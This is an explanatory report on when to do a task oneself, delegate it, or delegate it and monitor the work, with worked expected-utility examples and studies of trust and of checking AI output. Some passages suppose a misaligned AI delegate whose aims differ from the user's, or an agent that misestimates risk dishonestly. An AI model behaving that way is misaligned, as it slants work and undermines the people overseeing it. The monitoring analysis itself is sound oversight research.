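# Doing a task oneself, delegating it, or delegating it with monitoring: rules for deciding

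## What are the three options, and what does the delegator need to know?

In delegation, one agent, the delegator, hands a task to another, the delegate. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Economists study delegation as a problem between a principal and an agent whose interests differ. Since the 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which programs work with or for one another, have treated it as a problem of trust. The delegator's choice is much the same in both fields. It can do the task itself, hand it over and rely on the result, or hand it over and monitor the work, ready to step in.

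A homeowner wants a bedroom painted before guests arrive on Saturday. She can paint it herself. She can give a painter the key on Monday and come back on Friday night. Or she can give the painter the key and look in every evening, while there is still time to have a bad wall redone. She can also leave the room as it is, which is sometimes the best choice.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. The agent can read the filings itself, delegate the job to another agent and forward the answer, or delegate it and check the figures against the filings before forwarding anything. It can also tell the user that it won't do the brief. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) further divides delegation by whether the agent uses a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, an outside agent it has come to trust, or one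 it has never worked with.

The brief comes from a thought experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), where human analysts delegate the work. Writing the brief by hand takes ninety minutes. One analyst gets a draft from an AI model, checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. Another gets the same draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves twenty-eight minutes but sends out two errors, which is worthwhile only if correcting each error later takes less than fourteen minutes.

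### Expected utility

Decision theorists compare options like these by their expected utility. For each option, the delegator multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results and subtracts the cost. If success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, an option that succeeds with probability p and costs c is worth pG − (1 − p)L − c, which equals p(G + L) − L − c. Every option that attempts the task contains the same −L, so it cancels when the delegator compares them, and the comparison depends on G and L only through their sum. That sum is the stakes, V, which is the difference in value between success and failure.

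The loss, L, still matters when comparing an option with abandoning the task, which is worth zero. In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) give the example of Claire, a chief executive whose project would gain her company $150,000 if it succeeded and lose it $100,000 if it failed. The stakes are $250,000, and even if the attempt cost nothing, Claire should drop the project if its chance of success is below 40%. If a failed attempt leaves the delegator no worse off than no attempt, L is zero and an option is worth pV − c.

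Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, add a safety limit to this sum by letting a delegator refuse any option whose possible damage exceeds a fixed threshold, no matter how unlikely the damage or how large the possible gain.

### The quantities and where they come from

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Trust: the delegator's estimate of the probability that the delegate, unwatched, will succeed at this task |
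| q | Probability that the delegator would succeed by doing the task itself |
| V | Stakes: the difference in value between success and failure |
| c_own | Cost of doing the task oneself |
| c_del | Cost of handing it over: explaining, waiting, paying |
| m | Cost of monitoring, that is, of gathering information on the work or its result |
| d | Probability that monitoring detects a failure |
| r | Probability that intervention turns a detected failure into a success |
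| k | Cost of intervention |

A benchmark can supply a first guess at p. In *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), experts compared AI and human work on 220 professional tasks without being told which was which, and preferred GPT-5's version outright 39% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, but that figure counts ties as well as wins, so the gap between the two numbers is not all progress. Neither number is exactly p, because a deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Win rates also fell as tasks got longer, so an average over many tasks may mislead a delegator deciding about one.

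A delegator can do better with its own record of the delegate, but a good record takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that a model errs on fewer than about 0.85% of drafts. By the same formula, ten clean drafts show only that the error rate is below 26%. So the amount of evidence behind p matters as well as p itself. Two homeowners may both put their painter's chance of success at 0.9, the first after a hundred jobs and the second on a friend's word. The two estimates are equivalent for a single decision today, but one botched wall should move the second homeowner's estimate much further than the first's.

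Delegators also need to know q, and Tomašev and colleagues count knowledge of one's own ability as part of well-calibrated trust. The value of q can be lower than people expect. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both alone and with an AI system's output, at least two weeks apart. Success meant agreeing with a panel of experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded on 36.8%.

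From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that d, the share of the AI's errors that the clinician caught, is about 9.3%. This estimate deserves little weight, because with 38 cases the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is one case. Their model also assumes that a checker never spoils a correct answer, so if a clinician caught many errors but wrongly overruled the AI just as often, they would infer that the clinician caught almost none. They present the exercise as a way of getting from data to parameters, and it is useful for that.

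Costs are easier to measure, because someone can time the work. The *GDPval* tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages (c_own), and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86 (m). The fee for GPT-5's attempt is less than a dollar, but c_del also includes the work of setting out the full context in the prompt, which the task-writers had already done and which a delegator ordinarily has to do. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, so a delegator who reduces c_del by writing a shorter prompt may also lower p.

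Monitoring detects more errors when the delegator spends more time on it. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of revealing an error not yet found. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking will find it 63% of the time and ten minutes 86%. Detection also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a program can check, with open-ended research, which takes expensive labour to check. They also distinguish reversible from irreversible tasks, which affects r and k. Anyone can rewrite a draft email, but it may be impossible to undo a sent email, an executed trade or a deleted database. If intervening means redoing the whole task, as Huang and colleagues assume, r equals q and k equals c_own.

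No benchmark can supply V, the time a defect takes to deal with. Defects range from a wrong colour on a slide to a wrong figure in a board memo, and Lijo does not set a general value for V. He calculates the value at which the decision changes. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three more defects per hundred tasks. It is worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. A delegator who cannot name V may still know whether it is above or below 600 minutes. Rare disasters make that harder to judge. Experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures in *GDPval* as catastrophic, and the savings that Patwardhan and colleagues calculate leave out the losses from such mistakes.

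### Trust as a set of beliefs

So far p has been a single number. The cognitive scientists Castelfranchi and Falcone object to starting with one. Their 1998 paper on software agents, *Principles of trust for MAS*, describes trust as a set of beliefs about a particular delegate and a particular goal. The delegator believes that the delegate is able to do the task, that circumstances will allow it, and that the delegate will actually go ahead. This last belief requires the delegator to believe both that the delegate intends to do the task and that it will persist in that intention.

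Castelfranchi and Falcone give each belief a degree of credibility between 0 and 1 and multiply:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness, where willingness = intention × persistence.

Suppose the homeowner is 95% sure that nothing outside the painter's control will get in the way, 90% sure that he can paint well, 95% sure that he means to do the job and 90% sure that he won't leave halfway for a better-paid one. The last two probabilities multiply to give his willingness, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.855, or about 0.73. The homeowner is at least 90% sure of each condition, but there is still roughly a one in four chance that the job won't get done.

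Multiplying the beliefs is valid only if they are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone acknowledge, and the result can be quite inaccurate if they are not. If the painter's four possible failings never coincided, their probabilities would add up to 30% and he would succeed 70% of the time. If they overlapped as much as possible, because a painter who lacks skill is also the one who gets discouraged and leaves, he would succeed 90% of the time. The product, 73%, is near the bottom of that range, so it underestimates the delegate's chance of success when failings tend to occur together. They often do. Castelfranchi and Falcone observe that a delegator who believes in a delegate's powers will also expect the delegate to create opportunities and deal with obstacles. One can correct the formula by estimating each factor on the assumption that the earlier ones hold (for example, how likely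 the painter is to persist, given that he is able and willing), but these probabilities are harder to estimate.

A second difficulty is that they use "credibility" to mean both how probable a belief is and how far the delegator trusts that belief. This treats p and the weight of evidence as the same, but the example of the two homeowners above shows that they differ.

A delegator can compute expected utility from a single probability, p, without knowing its components. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that talk of trust adds nothing to talk of calculated risk, and Castelfranchi and Falcone concede the point if trust is only a subjective probability. They reply that the delegator needs the components to decide what to do when p is low. A painter who lacks skill needs training, one who might leave needs a reason to stay, and if the trouble is a damp wall, no change in the painter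 will help. The probability is enough for choosing among the three options at a given moment, but they seem right that a delegator who wants to raise it has to know what is keeping it low.

### Control, and why the definitions matter

Watching is of little use to the homeowner if she can't act on what she sees. A definition from Castelfranchi and Falcone's later work, quoted by Loi and colleagues, therefore includes both finding out whether the delegate has carried out the action (feedback) and dealing with deviations and unforeseen events (intervention). Loi and colleagues call the two together "monitoring", but this report calls them "control" and uses "monitoring" only for feedback.

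*Trust and control* (2000), by the same pair, also distinguishes two functions of control. Influencing control aims to prevent mistakes and violations, while correcting control aims to prevent damage after they happen. The homeowner influences the painter if he takes more care because she has said she will drop by every evening. She corrects the work if she notices that he has skipped the sanding and gets him to do it before the top coat. Correction does not change p, and its benefit depends on d and r. Influence changes the chance that the first attempt succeeds, for better or worse, which is why p has to be defined for an unwatched delegate. Control also requires some trust in whoever or whatever does the checking.

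People often speak of trusting someone and checking on them as opposites. A parent who reads a teenager's messages, for example, can hardly claim to trust the teenager. Loi and colleagues base a measure of trust on this intuition, which they find in several earlier philosophers, including Annette Baier. One of their axioms is that more monitoring means less trust if the delegate's perceived reliability stays the same. Full trust has a value of 1 and means no monitoring.

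Claire's project shows what this does. She thinks her team has a 60% chance of success if she leaves it alone and an 86% chance if she spends $65,000 on supervision. Her measured trust is 0.55 with that supervision and would be 1 with none, even though she would still think failure 40% likely. The project's expected value is $50,000 either way, because the supervision raises it to $115,000 but costs $65,000. With the reliability function that Loi and colleagues assign to Claire, each dollar of supervision up to $100,000 adds exactly one dollar to the expected value before costs. She could therefore spend any amount in that range without changing her expected return or her opinion of her team, and her measured trust could be anywhere from 1 down to 0.48.

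This may well be what people mean when they say they trust someone, but it settles by definition how monitoring relates to trust. A delegator deciding how closely to watch needs that question left open. Loi and colleagues describe a delegate so forgetful of advice that supervising it is a waste of effort. The delegator leaves it alone because it is unreliable, and would have reason to watch it more closely if it became more conscientious. To describe that case, we have to treat p as an estimate of what the delegate will do, and monitoring as a separate choice the delegator makes based on p, the stakes and the chance that stepping in will help.

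## When is it better to hand a task over than to do it oneself?

Suppose first that the delegator can't watch the delegate, or has decided not to. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treats the decision to delegate in this case as a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. An Amsterdam shipyard wouldn't release his ship until it received £200,000, and a weekend in the yard would cost him at least £20,000. The bank's manager arranged the payment within minutes, as a loan with no contract. Hambros could expect more business from the shipowner if he repaid the loan, but would lose £200,000 if he didn't.

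Let p be the probability that he repays, G the bank's gain if he does and L its loss if he doesn't. On average the bet is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's rule, which he repeated in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990):

trust when p/(1 − p) > L/G.

The odds of success have to be better than the ratio of the possible loss (L) to the possible gain (G), so the probability of success (p) must be greater than L/(G + L). By the same formula, Claire should drop her project if its chance of success is below 40%. Coleman gives no figure for the shipowner's future business, but if it was worth £10,000 to Hambros, L/G was 20 and the manager needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment.

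A delegator can also make trust easier by reducing L, the potential loss. Coleman describes a farmer who brought his hay baler to a stranger's field before the rain came and asked only for the cost of the fuel. He stood to lose an afternoon and perhaps the baler, and to gain a neighbour's help in a future emergency. Driving the baler himself made damage less likely, so he needed less confidence in the stranger.

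Coleman's rule compares trusting with doing nothing. That suits the bank, which can't repay its own loan, but a delegator who could do the task itself has a better alternative than doing nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the bank's position strong dependence, because the delegator needs the delegate. In weak dependence, the delegator could manage alone but expects to do better by relying on someone else. This calls for a fuller comparison, and in their 1998 paper Castelfranchi and Falcone had already based one on the degree of trust. The delegator compares the expected utility of every option, including doing the task itself, and delegates if delegating has the highest expected utility. Their later work also includes other possible delegates in the comparison.

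### The threshold

Delegating without monitoring is worth pV − c_del, and doing the task oneself is worth qV − c_own, leaving out the −L that both contain. Delegating is better when

pV − c_del > qV − c_own,

and rearranging gives

p > q − (c_own − c_del)/V.

The delegate may be less reliable than the delegator by as much as the saving in cost, divided by the stakes.

An analyst needs a one-page brief on three companies. A correct brief is worth 100 points more to her than a faulty one (V = 100). She would get it right 95% of the time (q = 0.95), but the work of writing it would take away 30 points (c_own = 30). Handing it over would take away 5, mostly for explaining what she wants (c_del = 5). Delegating therefore saves her 25 points, so it is better if the other person's chance of getting the brief right is above a threshold of 0.95 − 25/100 = 0.70.

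Writing the brief herself is worth 95 − 30 = 65 points, and giving it to a delegate who succeeds 80% of the time is worth 80 − 5 = 75. She should delegate even though he fails four times as often as she does, because the extra failures lose her 15 points on average and delegating saves her 25. If his probability of success, p, were 0.70, the two options would be equal. Each hundredth above or below that changes the value of delegating by only one point, so a delegator who is unsure whether p is 0.68 or 0.72 needn't agonise over the choice.

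The availability of another delegate can raise the probability of success, p, that the first delegate needs to get the job. Suppose a specialist would succeed 90% of the time, but engaging her would use up 20 points. Delegating to her is worth 70 points, more than the 65 from the analyst doing the task, so the first delegate now needs a p above 0.75. In general, if the best alternative is worth B, the delegator should delegate when p exceeds (B + c_del)/V.

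Leaving the task undone may also be an option. If a faulty brief does no more harm than no brief, the analyst should write one herself only if V is above about 32, because below that her 30 points of work exceed her expected gain. At V = 25, she should compare delegating with doing nothing, and a delegate who succeeds more than 20% of the time is worth using.

### Higher stakes and busier delegators

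If the stakes rise while the costs stay the same, the saving in cost matters less and the threshold moves up towards q, the delegator's own success rate.

| Stakes (V) | Threshold for p | Clean drafts needed to show that p is above it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 9 |
| 200 | 0.825 | 16 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.925 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 0.9475 | 56 |

The last column applies Lijo's formula for error-free audits to each threshold. A delegator who maximises expected utility strictly needs only its best estimate of p, not 95% confidence. But a mistake of a given size in p reduces expected utility by a hundred times as much at V = 10,000 as at V = 100, so evidence about p is more valuable at the higher V, where it is also harder to get.

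When delegating costs less than doing the task oneself, the reliability required of the delegate never exceeds q, the delegator's own reliability, however high the stakes. A delegate who costs less and is more reliable than the delegator should therefore get the task whatever the stakes. The importance of a task is a good reason to keep it only if the delegator is also better at it.

Whether to delegate a task depends partly on what else one could do with the time. Suppose the 30 points stand for ninety minutes of the analyst's time on an ordinary day. On a day when a client is waiting and each minute is worth twice as much, writing the brief takes 60 points' worth of her time. If the 5 points for handing it over also stand for her time, they become 10. The threshold then falls to 0.95 − 50/100 = 0.45. On a slack day, when a minute is worth half as much as usual, it rises to 0.825. The same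 delegate can therefore be good enough on a busy day but not on a slack one, and a busy expert may sensibly hand work to someone who is clearly worse at it.

So far we have assumed that a success is worth the same no matter who achieves it. That may be wrong when the delegate is an AI system whose aims differ from the delegator's, or which can do things the delegator can't. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating to such a system in a particular context can be the best choice in expectation despite significant misalignment, if the system is more accurate than the delegator or can do more. Trusting it with every problem, whatever the context, would require near-perfect alignment.

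The analyst's numbers illustrate both effects. If a system can compare sixty companies instead of three, and its successful brief is worth 150 points to her, it needs to succeed only 47% of the time to beat the 65 she gets by doing the task herself. If it reads all three filings correctly but slants the brief towards something she doesn't care about, so that a success is worth only 80, it needs to succeed 87.5% of the time.

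### An early version for software agents

The computer scientist Stephen Marsh proposed a "cooperation threshold" for software agents in 1994. In a later textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations*, he explains it by asking how much an agent trusts another agent in a given situation and how much trust it needs.

trust it has = utility × importance × general trust in the other agent

trust it needs = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

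The agent cooperates if utility × general trust × competence is greater than risk. Importance does not affect the decision because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. With utility at 0.8, general trust at 0.7, competence at 0.9 and risk at 0.3, the product is about 0.50, so the agent cooperates whether the situation is trivial or vital.

The test resembles Coleman's in weighing a likely gain against a risk. It also has no term for how well the agent would do alone, so an agent can use it to decide whether to cooperate but not whether it would be better off doing the job itself. Marsh wanted a model simple enough for the people who rely on it to understand, and left the choice of inputs to its users. The drawback is that his quantities are scores between fixed limits, and nobody can check them against a success rate or a bill, as they can with p, q and the costs.

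### Does it matter why the delegate might fail?

The threshold uses a single probability of success, p, regardless of what determines it. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that two delegators who see the same chance of success may reasonably decide differently. For example, one may trust the delegate completely but think the task is nearly impossible, while the other thinks the task is easy but doubts the delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that, depending on their temperaments or rules of thumb, people will accept one of these risks and refuse the other.

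This is plausible as a description of people but weaker as an objection to the rule, because the reason for the doubt usually changes something else in the formula. Suppose the analyst puts p at 0.65. If she doubts only the delegate's ability, she should write the brief herself, which is worth 65 points, compared with 60 for delegating. But suppose the delegate is nearly as good as she is, and p is 0.65 because there is a 30% chance that one company won't publish its filing in time. Her own chance of success then falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so doing the work herself is worth only 36.5 points, while delegating is still worth 60. The same p can therefore lead to opposite decisions, as Castelfranchi and Falcone say, but the ordinary rule already gives both decisions once the analyst includes the effect of bad circumstances on her own chance of success.

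This also qualifies their claim that a delegator needs less trust in the delegate when the circumstances are safe. The claim holds when the alternative is to leave the task undone, but when the alternative is to do it oneself, safe circumstances call for more trust. If the filings are certain to arrive, the delegate has to succeed 70% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that they won't arrive, he has to succeed in only about 59% of the cases where they do, because the analyst's advantage over him is worth less while the task would take just as much of her time.

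How much harm a failure does can depend on whether the delegate was unable or unwilling to do the task. A delegate who can't find a figure may leave a gap, while one who can't be bothered to look may make it up. If a brief with an honest gap is worth 40 points more than one with a false figure, a delegate whose p is 0.65 and whose failures are all honest gaps is worth 65 + 0.35 × 40 − 5 = 74 points, which is more than the analyst's own 65. A delegator who minds betrayal more than bad luck can count that as part of the loss too.

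Knowing the cause of the doubt may also reveal new options, as it did with the painter who needed training. Suppose another 5 points' worth of explanation would raise p from 0.65 to 0.85. Delegating is then worth 85 − 10 = 75 points, so the analyst should explain and delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone are therefore right that p alone is not enough to decide, but q, V, c_del and the list of options capture the missing information.

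### Is it trust or only calculated risk?

If an expected-utility calculation accounts for everything in the decision, the word "trust" may add nothing. Williamson (1993) made this objection in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, using Coleman's example of Hambros's loan to a shipowner. Hambros knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him. Those facts explain the loan, and in Williamson's view, adding that the manager trusted the shipowner only confuses the explanation.

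Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, defends much of this. If trust means a high enough estimate of the chance that someone will perform, as it does for Coleman, then "trust" is just a label for the estimate. This holds even when people form the estimate by instinct or out of loyalty. A banker who lends on a gut feeling still expects repayment and takes a risk on that expectation.

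Williamson's definition of calculation, which Cohen quotes, is almost the same as the rule above. The parties know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take cost-effective precautions, go ahead only if they expect a net gain, and choose the partner who offers the largest gain. Williamson reserved the word "trust" for relations between family, friends and lovers, and thought that cooperation elsewhere rests on coinciding interests. Karpik (2014), in *Trust*, questions how general and realistic the conditions for such cooperation are.

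Castelfranchi and Falcone's best reply is about where the probability comes from. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter will walk home with a schoolmate. He asks his son about the schoolmate's character and upbringing, not for the probability that the boy will harm her. He doesn't care about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that starts from the probability can't explain why some of these facts matter and others don't, or why a promise, a contract or some training should change the number.

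Cohen argues that to trust someone is to rely on their commitment to do something, rather than to make a bet. One can still have calculated reasons for relying on that commitment. He compares two firms that each make a deal without a contract. One goes ahead because it knows its partner stands to make a large profit by carrying out the deal, and the other because its partner has given its word. The deals would look the same to an observer, but only the second firm trusts its partner.

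If the market turned and the partner's profit disappeared, the first firm would lose its only reason to expect the partner to perform, and should lower p at once. The second firm would still have the promise, however much that is worth. So the basis for p affects how a delegator should revise it, even when two delegators start from the same figure. Williamson's objection still holds for a single choice with fixed estimates.

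### Damage that no probability can excuse

Castelfranchi and Falcone's fixed cap on acceptable damage conflicts with the continuity assumption in expected utility theory, under which a rational agent would accept a small enough chance of any disaster in exchange for a gain. Most people accept such a risk when they drive to the shops. The cap rules out any chance of a loss above it, however small, which leads to odd results near the limit. If the analyst sets her cap at 1,000 points, she must refuse a delegate who has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing her 1,001, an expected loss of about a millionth of a point. Yet the cap allows a delegate who has an even chance of losing her 999, so he can be rejected only on other grounds in the calculation. It also allows a thousand separate delegations that each put 999 points at risk. Her own work might contain a ruinous mistake too, so if she applies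 the cap consistently, she may have no options left.

A delegator can use ordinary expected utility to deal with disasters, without adding a cap, if she has usable numbers for them. If 3% of a delegate's failures were catastrophic, the same share as GPT-5's in *GDPval*, and his p was 0.80, about 0.6% of his briefs would be catastrophic. For the analyst, delegating to him was 10 points better than writing the brief herself, so she should stop delegating if a catastrophe is more than about 1,700 points worse than an ordinary failure, assuming she never makes such mistakes.

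The case for a cap is much stronger when the estimates are unreliable. Suppose a failure could cost a million points and the analyst puts its probability at one in a million. The expected loss is 1 point, and delegating still looks 9 points better. Now suppose she also sees a 1% chance that she has misunderstood the delegate and the real probability is one in a thousand. That adds 10 points to the expected loss, so she should write the brief herself. Almost all of the expected loss now comes from the chance that her estimate is wrong. She has very little evidence about that chance, because even after hundreds of clean drafts she couldn't tell one in a million from one in a thousand. A cap is a crude way to keep the decision from depending on such an estimate.

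A limit on the possible loss is also useful when one party chooses the delegate and another would bear the loss. A firm that lets an AI agent hire other agents can't easily check whether the agent estimated a tiny probability honestly and competently, but it can check whether the agent gave anyone access to an account holding more than a set amount.

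## When is monitoring worth its price?

Suppose the analyst hands over the brief and checks it against the filings before it goes to the client. If the delegate got it right, which happens with probability p, the check changes nothing. If he got it wrong, she notices with probability d, pays k to correct it, and succeeds in correcting it with probability r. A failure she detects is therefore worth rV − k to her, and a failure she misses is worth nothing. She pays for the handover and the check whatever happens, so monitored delegation is worth

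pV + (1 − p)d(rV − k) − c_del − m.

Delegating without monitoring is worth pV − c_del, so monitoring is worth its price when

(1 − p)d(rV − k) > m.

The left-hand side multiplies how often the delegate fails by how often she notices a failure and by how much she gains from noticing it. For now, p is fixed, so the delegate works equally well whether or not anyone checks.

### Three bands of trust

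Checking a brief takes 8 points' worth of the analyst's time (m = 8) and reveals 80% of faulty briefs (d = 0.8). Correcting a faulty brief takes another 10 points' worth (k = 10) and works 90% of the time (r = 0.9). On average, she gains 90 − 10 = 80 points from each failure she detects, so monitoring gains her 0.8 × 80 = 64 points per failure.

If a delegate succeeds on 80% of briefs, checking his work gains the delegator 12.8 points per brief but uses up 8, a net gain of 4.8. If he succeeds with probability p, monitored delegation is worth 51 + 36p points per brief.

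| Trust (p) | Write it herself | Delegate and monitor | Delegate without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | **65** | 61.8 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 65 | **69** | 45 |
| 0.70 | 65 | **76.2** | 65 |
| 0.80 | 65 | **79.8** | 75 |
| 0.90 | 65 | 83.4 | **85** |

She should write the brief herself if p is below 0.39, delegate and monitor if p is between 0.39 and 0.875, and delegate without monitoring if p is higher.

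With monitoring, she needs a delegate who succeeds at least 39% of the time, rather than more than 70%. A delegate who gets only half his briefs right is worth using, because she corrects 72% of the rest (0.8 × 0.9), which brings the share of all briefs that end up correct to 86%. But if his errors are harder to find and she detects fewer than 70% of them, she should write the briefs herself.

Greater trust can therefore lead the analyst either to start monitoring or to stop. If her estimate of p rises from 0.30 to 0.50, she starts delegating the task and monitors the work. If it rises from 0.80 to 0.90, she keeps delegating but stops monitoring. So an observer who sees her checking someone's work can't tell whether her trust in him has recently grown or shrunk.

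### What happens when the price or the stakes change

A higher price for monitoring narrows the middle band from both ends. The band runs from 0.50 to 0.81 at m = 12 and from 0.61 to 0.75 at m = 16. It disappears at m = 19.2, when both ends meet at 0.70. Monitoring is most useful at that level of trust, because writing the brief herself and delegating it unmonitored are equally good for the analyst. A delegate with p = 0.70 fails 30% of the time, so monitoring is worth 30% of 64 points, or 19.2. If its price is higher than that, the analyst should not monitor at any level of trust.

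Higher stakes move the whole band upwards if the costs stay the same.

| Stakes (V) | Monitoring is best from p = | to p = |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.875 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.999 |

At the top end, a check costing 8 points is worth it until the delegate is nearly perfect. The bottom end levels off at a success rate of about 82%, well below the analyst's own 95%. A delegate who succeeds 82% of the time and has 72% of his failures corrected produces a correct brief 95% of the time, as often as the analyst working alone.

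The last two rows slightly favor the delegate because they compare his checked work with the analyst's unchecked work. Once V is above about 233, her 5% failure rate would justify a check too. If she is as good at finding her own errors as his, the band starts at 0.86 for stakes of 1,000 and at 0.94 for stakes of 10,000. People may well be worse at spotting their own mistakes, in which case the true figures lie between these and the ones in the table.

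### False alarms

So far we have assumed that the analyst never objects to a correct brief. Suppose instead that she objects to 10% of correct briefs and loses the same 10 points on each false alarm, because she rechecks the filings until she finds that nothing was wrong. False alarms then take away an average of 0.1 × 10 × p = p points per brief, so monitored delegation is worth 51 + 35p. The band narrows slightly, to between 0.40 and 0.86, and the highest price at which monitoring can be worthwhile falls from 19.2 to 18.5.

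False alarms do more harm if her intervention can make a correct brief wrong. If a correct brief stays correct only 90% of the time after she intervenes, each false alarm lowers her expected value by another 10 points, and the band runs from 0.41 to 0.85.

With a good delegate, most alarms are false. At p = 0.80, two in three alarms indicate a real error, but at p = 0.95 only three in ten do. If false alarms take up her time but do no other harm, alarms stop being worth investigating when p is above about 0.985. Monitoring then wastes 8 points, because she should ignore its alarms.

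This affects which check she should choose. A stricter check might flag 90% of faulty briefs instead of 80%, but also 30% of correct ones instead of 10%. If both checks cost 8 points and false alarms again only waste her time, they are equally good for a delegate with p = 0.80. The stricter check is better for a less reliable delegate, who makes more errors for it to catch, and the milder one is better for a more reliable delegate.

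### Finding out too late

The homeowner can see a badly painted wall as easily on Friday night as on Wednesday, but by Friday night it is too late to have it redone before her guests arrive. In the formula, d is the same on both evenings but r is about zero on Friday, so she would spend m on looking and gain nothing.

Information is useful to a decision-maker only if some possible finding would lead her to act differently. Monitoring is therefore worthless when intervention is possible but would lose more than it gains, that is, when rV is less than k. The analyst shouldn't check a brief with stakes below about 11 points, because she wouldn't bother to correct it. This holds for any single task with a delegate who works the same way watched or unwatched. If she will be delegating again, checking may also teach her whom to hire next time.

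The power to stop a delegate's work may be enough to justify monitoring, even when the delegator can't improve the work. Suppose the analyst has no time to fix the brief but can still withhold it, and sending the client nothing is 40 points better than sending a false figure. Detecting 80% of failures then gains her an average of 32 points per failure, so the check is worth its 8 points if p is below 0.75. If an AI agent sends emails or executes trades, the delegator has to be able to stop it before it acts. When someone reads a complete log the next morning, d may be high and r zero.

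### When someone else bears the loss

At the edges of the middle band, the analyst is indifferent between two options that lead to different results. If the delegate's p is just below 0.875, she checks his work, and 3.5% of the briefs that reach the client are faulty. If it is just above 0.875, she doesn't check, and 12.5% are faulty. For her, the time saved makes up for the extra failures, but the client gets more than three times as many faulty briefs and saves no time.

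Huang and colleagues build a model around this conflict. Their delegator is a worker in an institution such as a hospital, who can do a task herself or give it to an AI system. If she delegates, she also decides how much effort to put into checking. More effort reveals more errors, with diminishing returns, and whenever she finds an error she redoes the whole task. Her gain from delegating, compared with doing the task herself, is

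(1 − p)d(qV − c_own) − m − (q − p)V + c_own − c_del.

This is the value of monitored delegation with r = q and k = c_own, minus the value of self-performance. The difference from the analyst's case is that the worker chooses m, and d depends on her choice. (If the analyst had to rewrite every faulty brief from scratch, monitoring would be best between 0.54 and 0.85.)

Workers in the model differ in how efficiently they do the task and in how many errors they find with the same checking effort. The main theorem divides them into three groups.

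| Best choice for the worker | Efficiency | Checking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task herself | Above a threshold | Below a limit that rises with efficiency |
| Delegate without checking | Below the threshold | Below a limit that falls with efficiency |
| Delegate and check | Any | Above the limit |

The efficiency threshold is the point at which doing the task oneself and delegating it unchecked are equally good, as in the two-option rule. Above the threshold, the minimum checking ability that makes monitoring worthwhile rises with efficiency, because a worker who can do the task easily has to be a good checker before delegating with monitoring is better than doing it oneself. Below the threshold, the minimum falls as efficiency rises, because a more efficient worker can redo a faulty task more easily and so gains more from finding the fault.

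#### Why small differences cause jumps

In their main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. By their formulas, a worker for whom the task takes 1 unit of effort should do every task herself if her checking ability is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is 0.36, she should delegate every task and put about three-quarters of the maximum effort into checking. This small increase in checking ability therefore lowers her success rate from 75% to about 74%.

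The jump occurs because the worker's total gain from delegating is the gain per task multiplied by the share of tasks she delegates. She should therefore delegate every task if the gain per task is even slightly positive, and none if it is slightly negative. Huang and colleagues suggest that such jumps explain why oversight failures can appear suddenly.

Two extensions of the model make a sudden change in quality less convincing for a whole workload. If delegating becomes steadily more troublesome as the delegated share grows, some workers delegate only part of their work. If tasks vary in difficulty, a worker switches on some tasks before others, so average quality changes more gradually. A sudden change is most likely where someone does the same kind of task repeatedly.

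#### How a better AI can make results worse

In the example, the institution has 26 units at stake and the worker has 14, and the institution gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does. Suppose the task takes effort worth 1.25 units to her, and she is a poor checker, with an ability of 0.1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she is ten percentage points more reliable than it is. That difference is worth 1.4 units to her, which is more than the effort, so she does the task herself.

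The institution then installs an AI that succeeds 70% of the time. Her advantage shrinks to 0.7 units, too little to justify the effort of doing the task herself, so she delegates. She doesn't check the AI's work either, because the first bit of checking would bring her only just over half the benefit needed to justify the effort. The success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and her value to the institution drops from about 7.1 to 6.2. In the example, the institution considers a worker qualified only if her value is at least 6.4, so the improvement in the AI has made her unqualified, even though she chose sensibly given her own interests.

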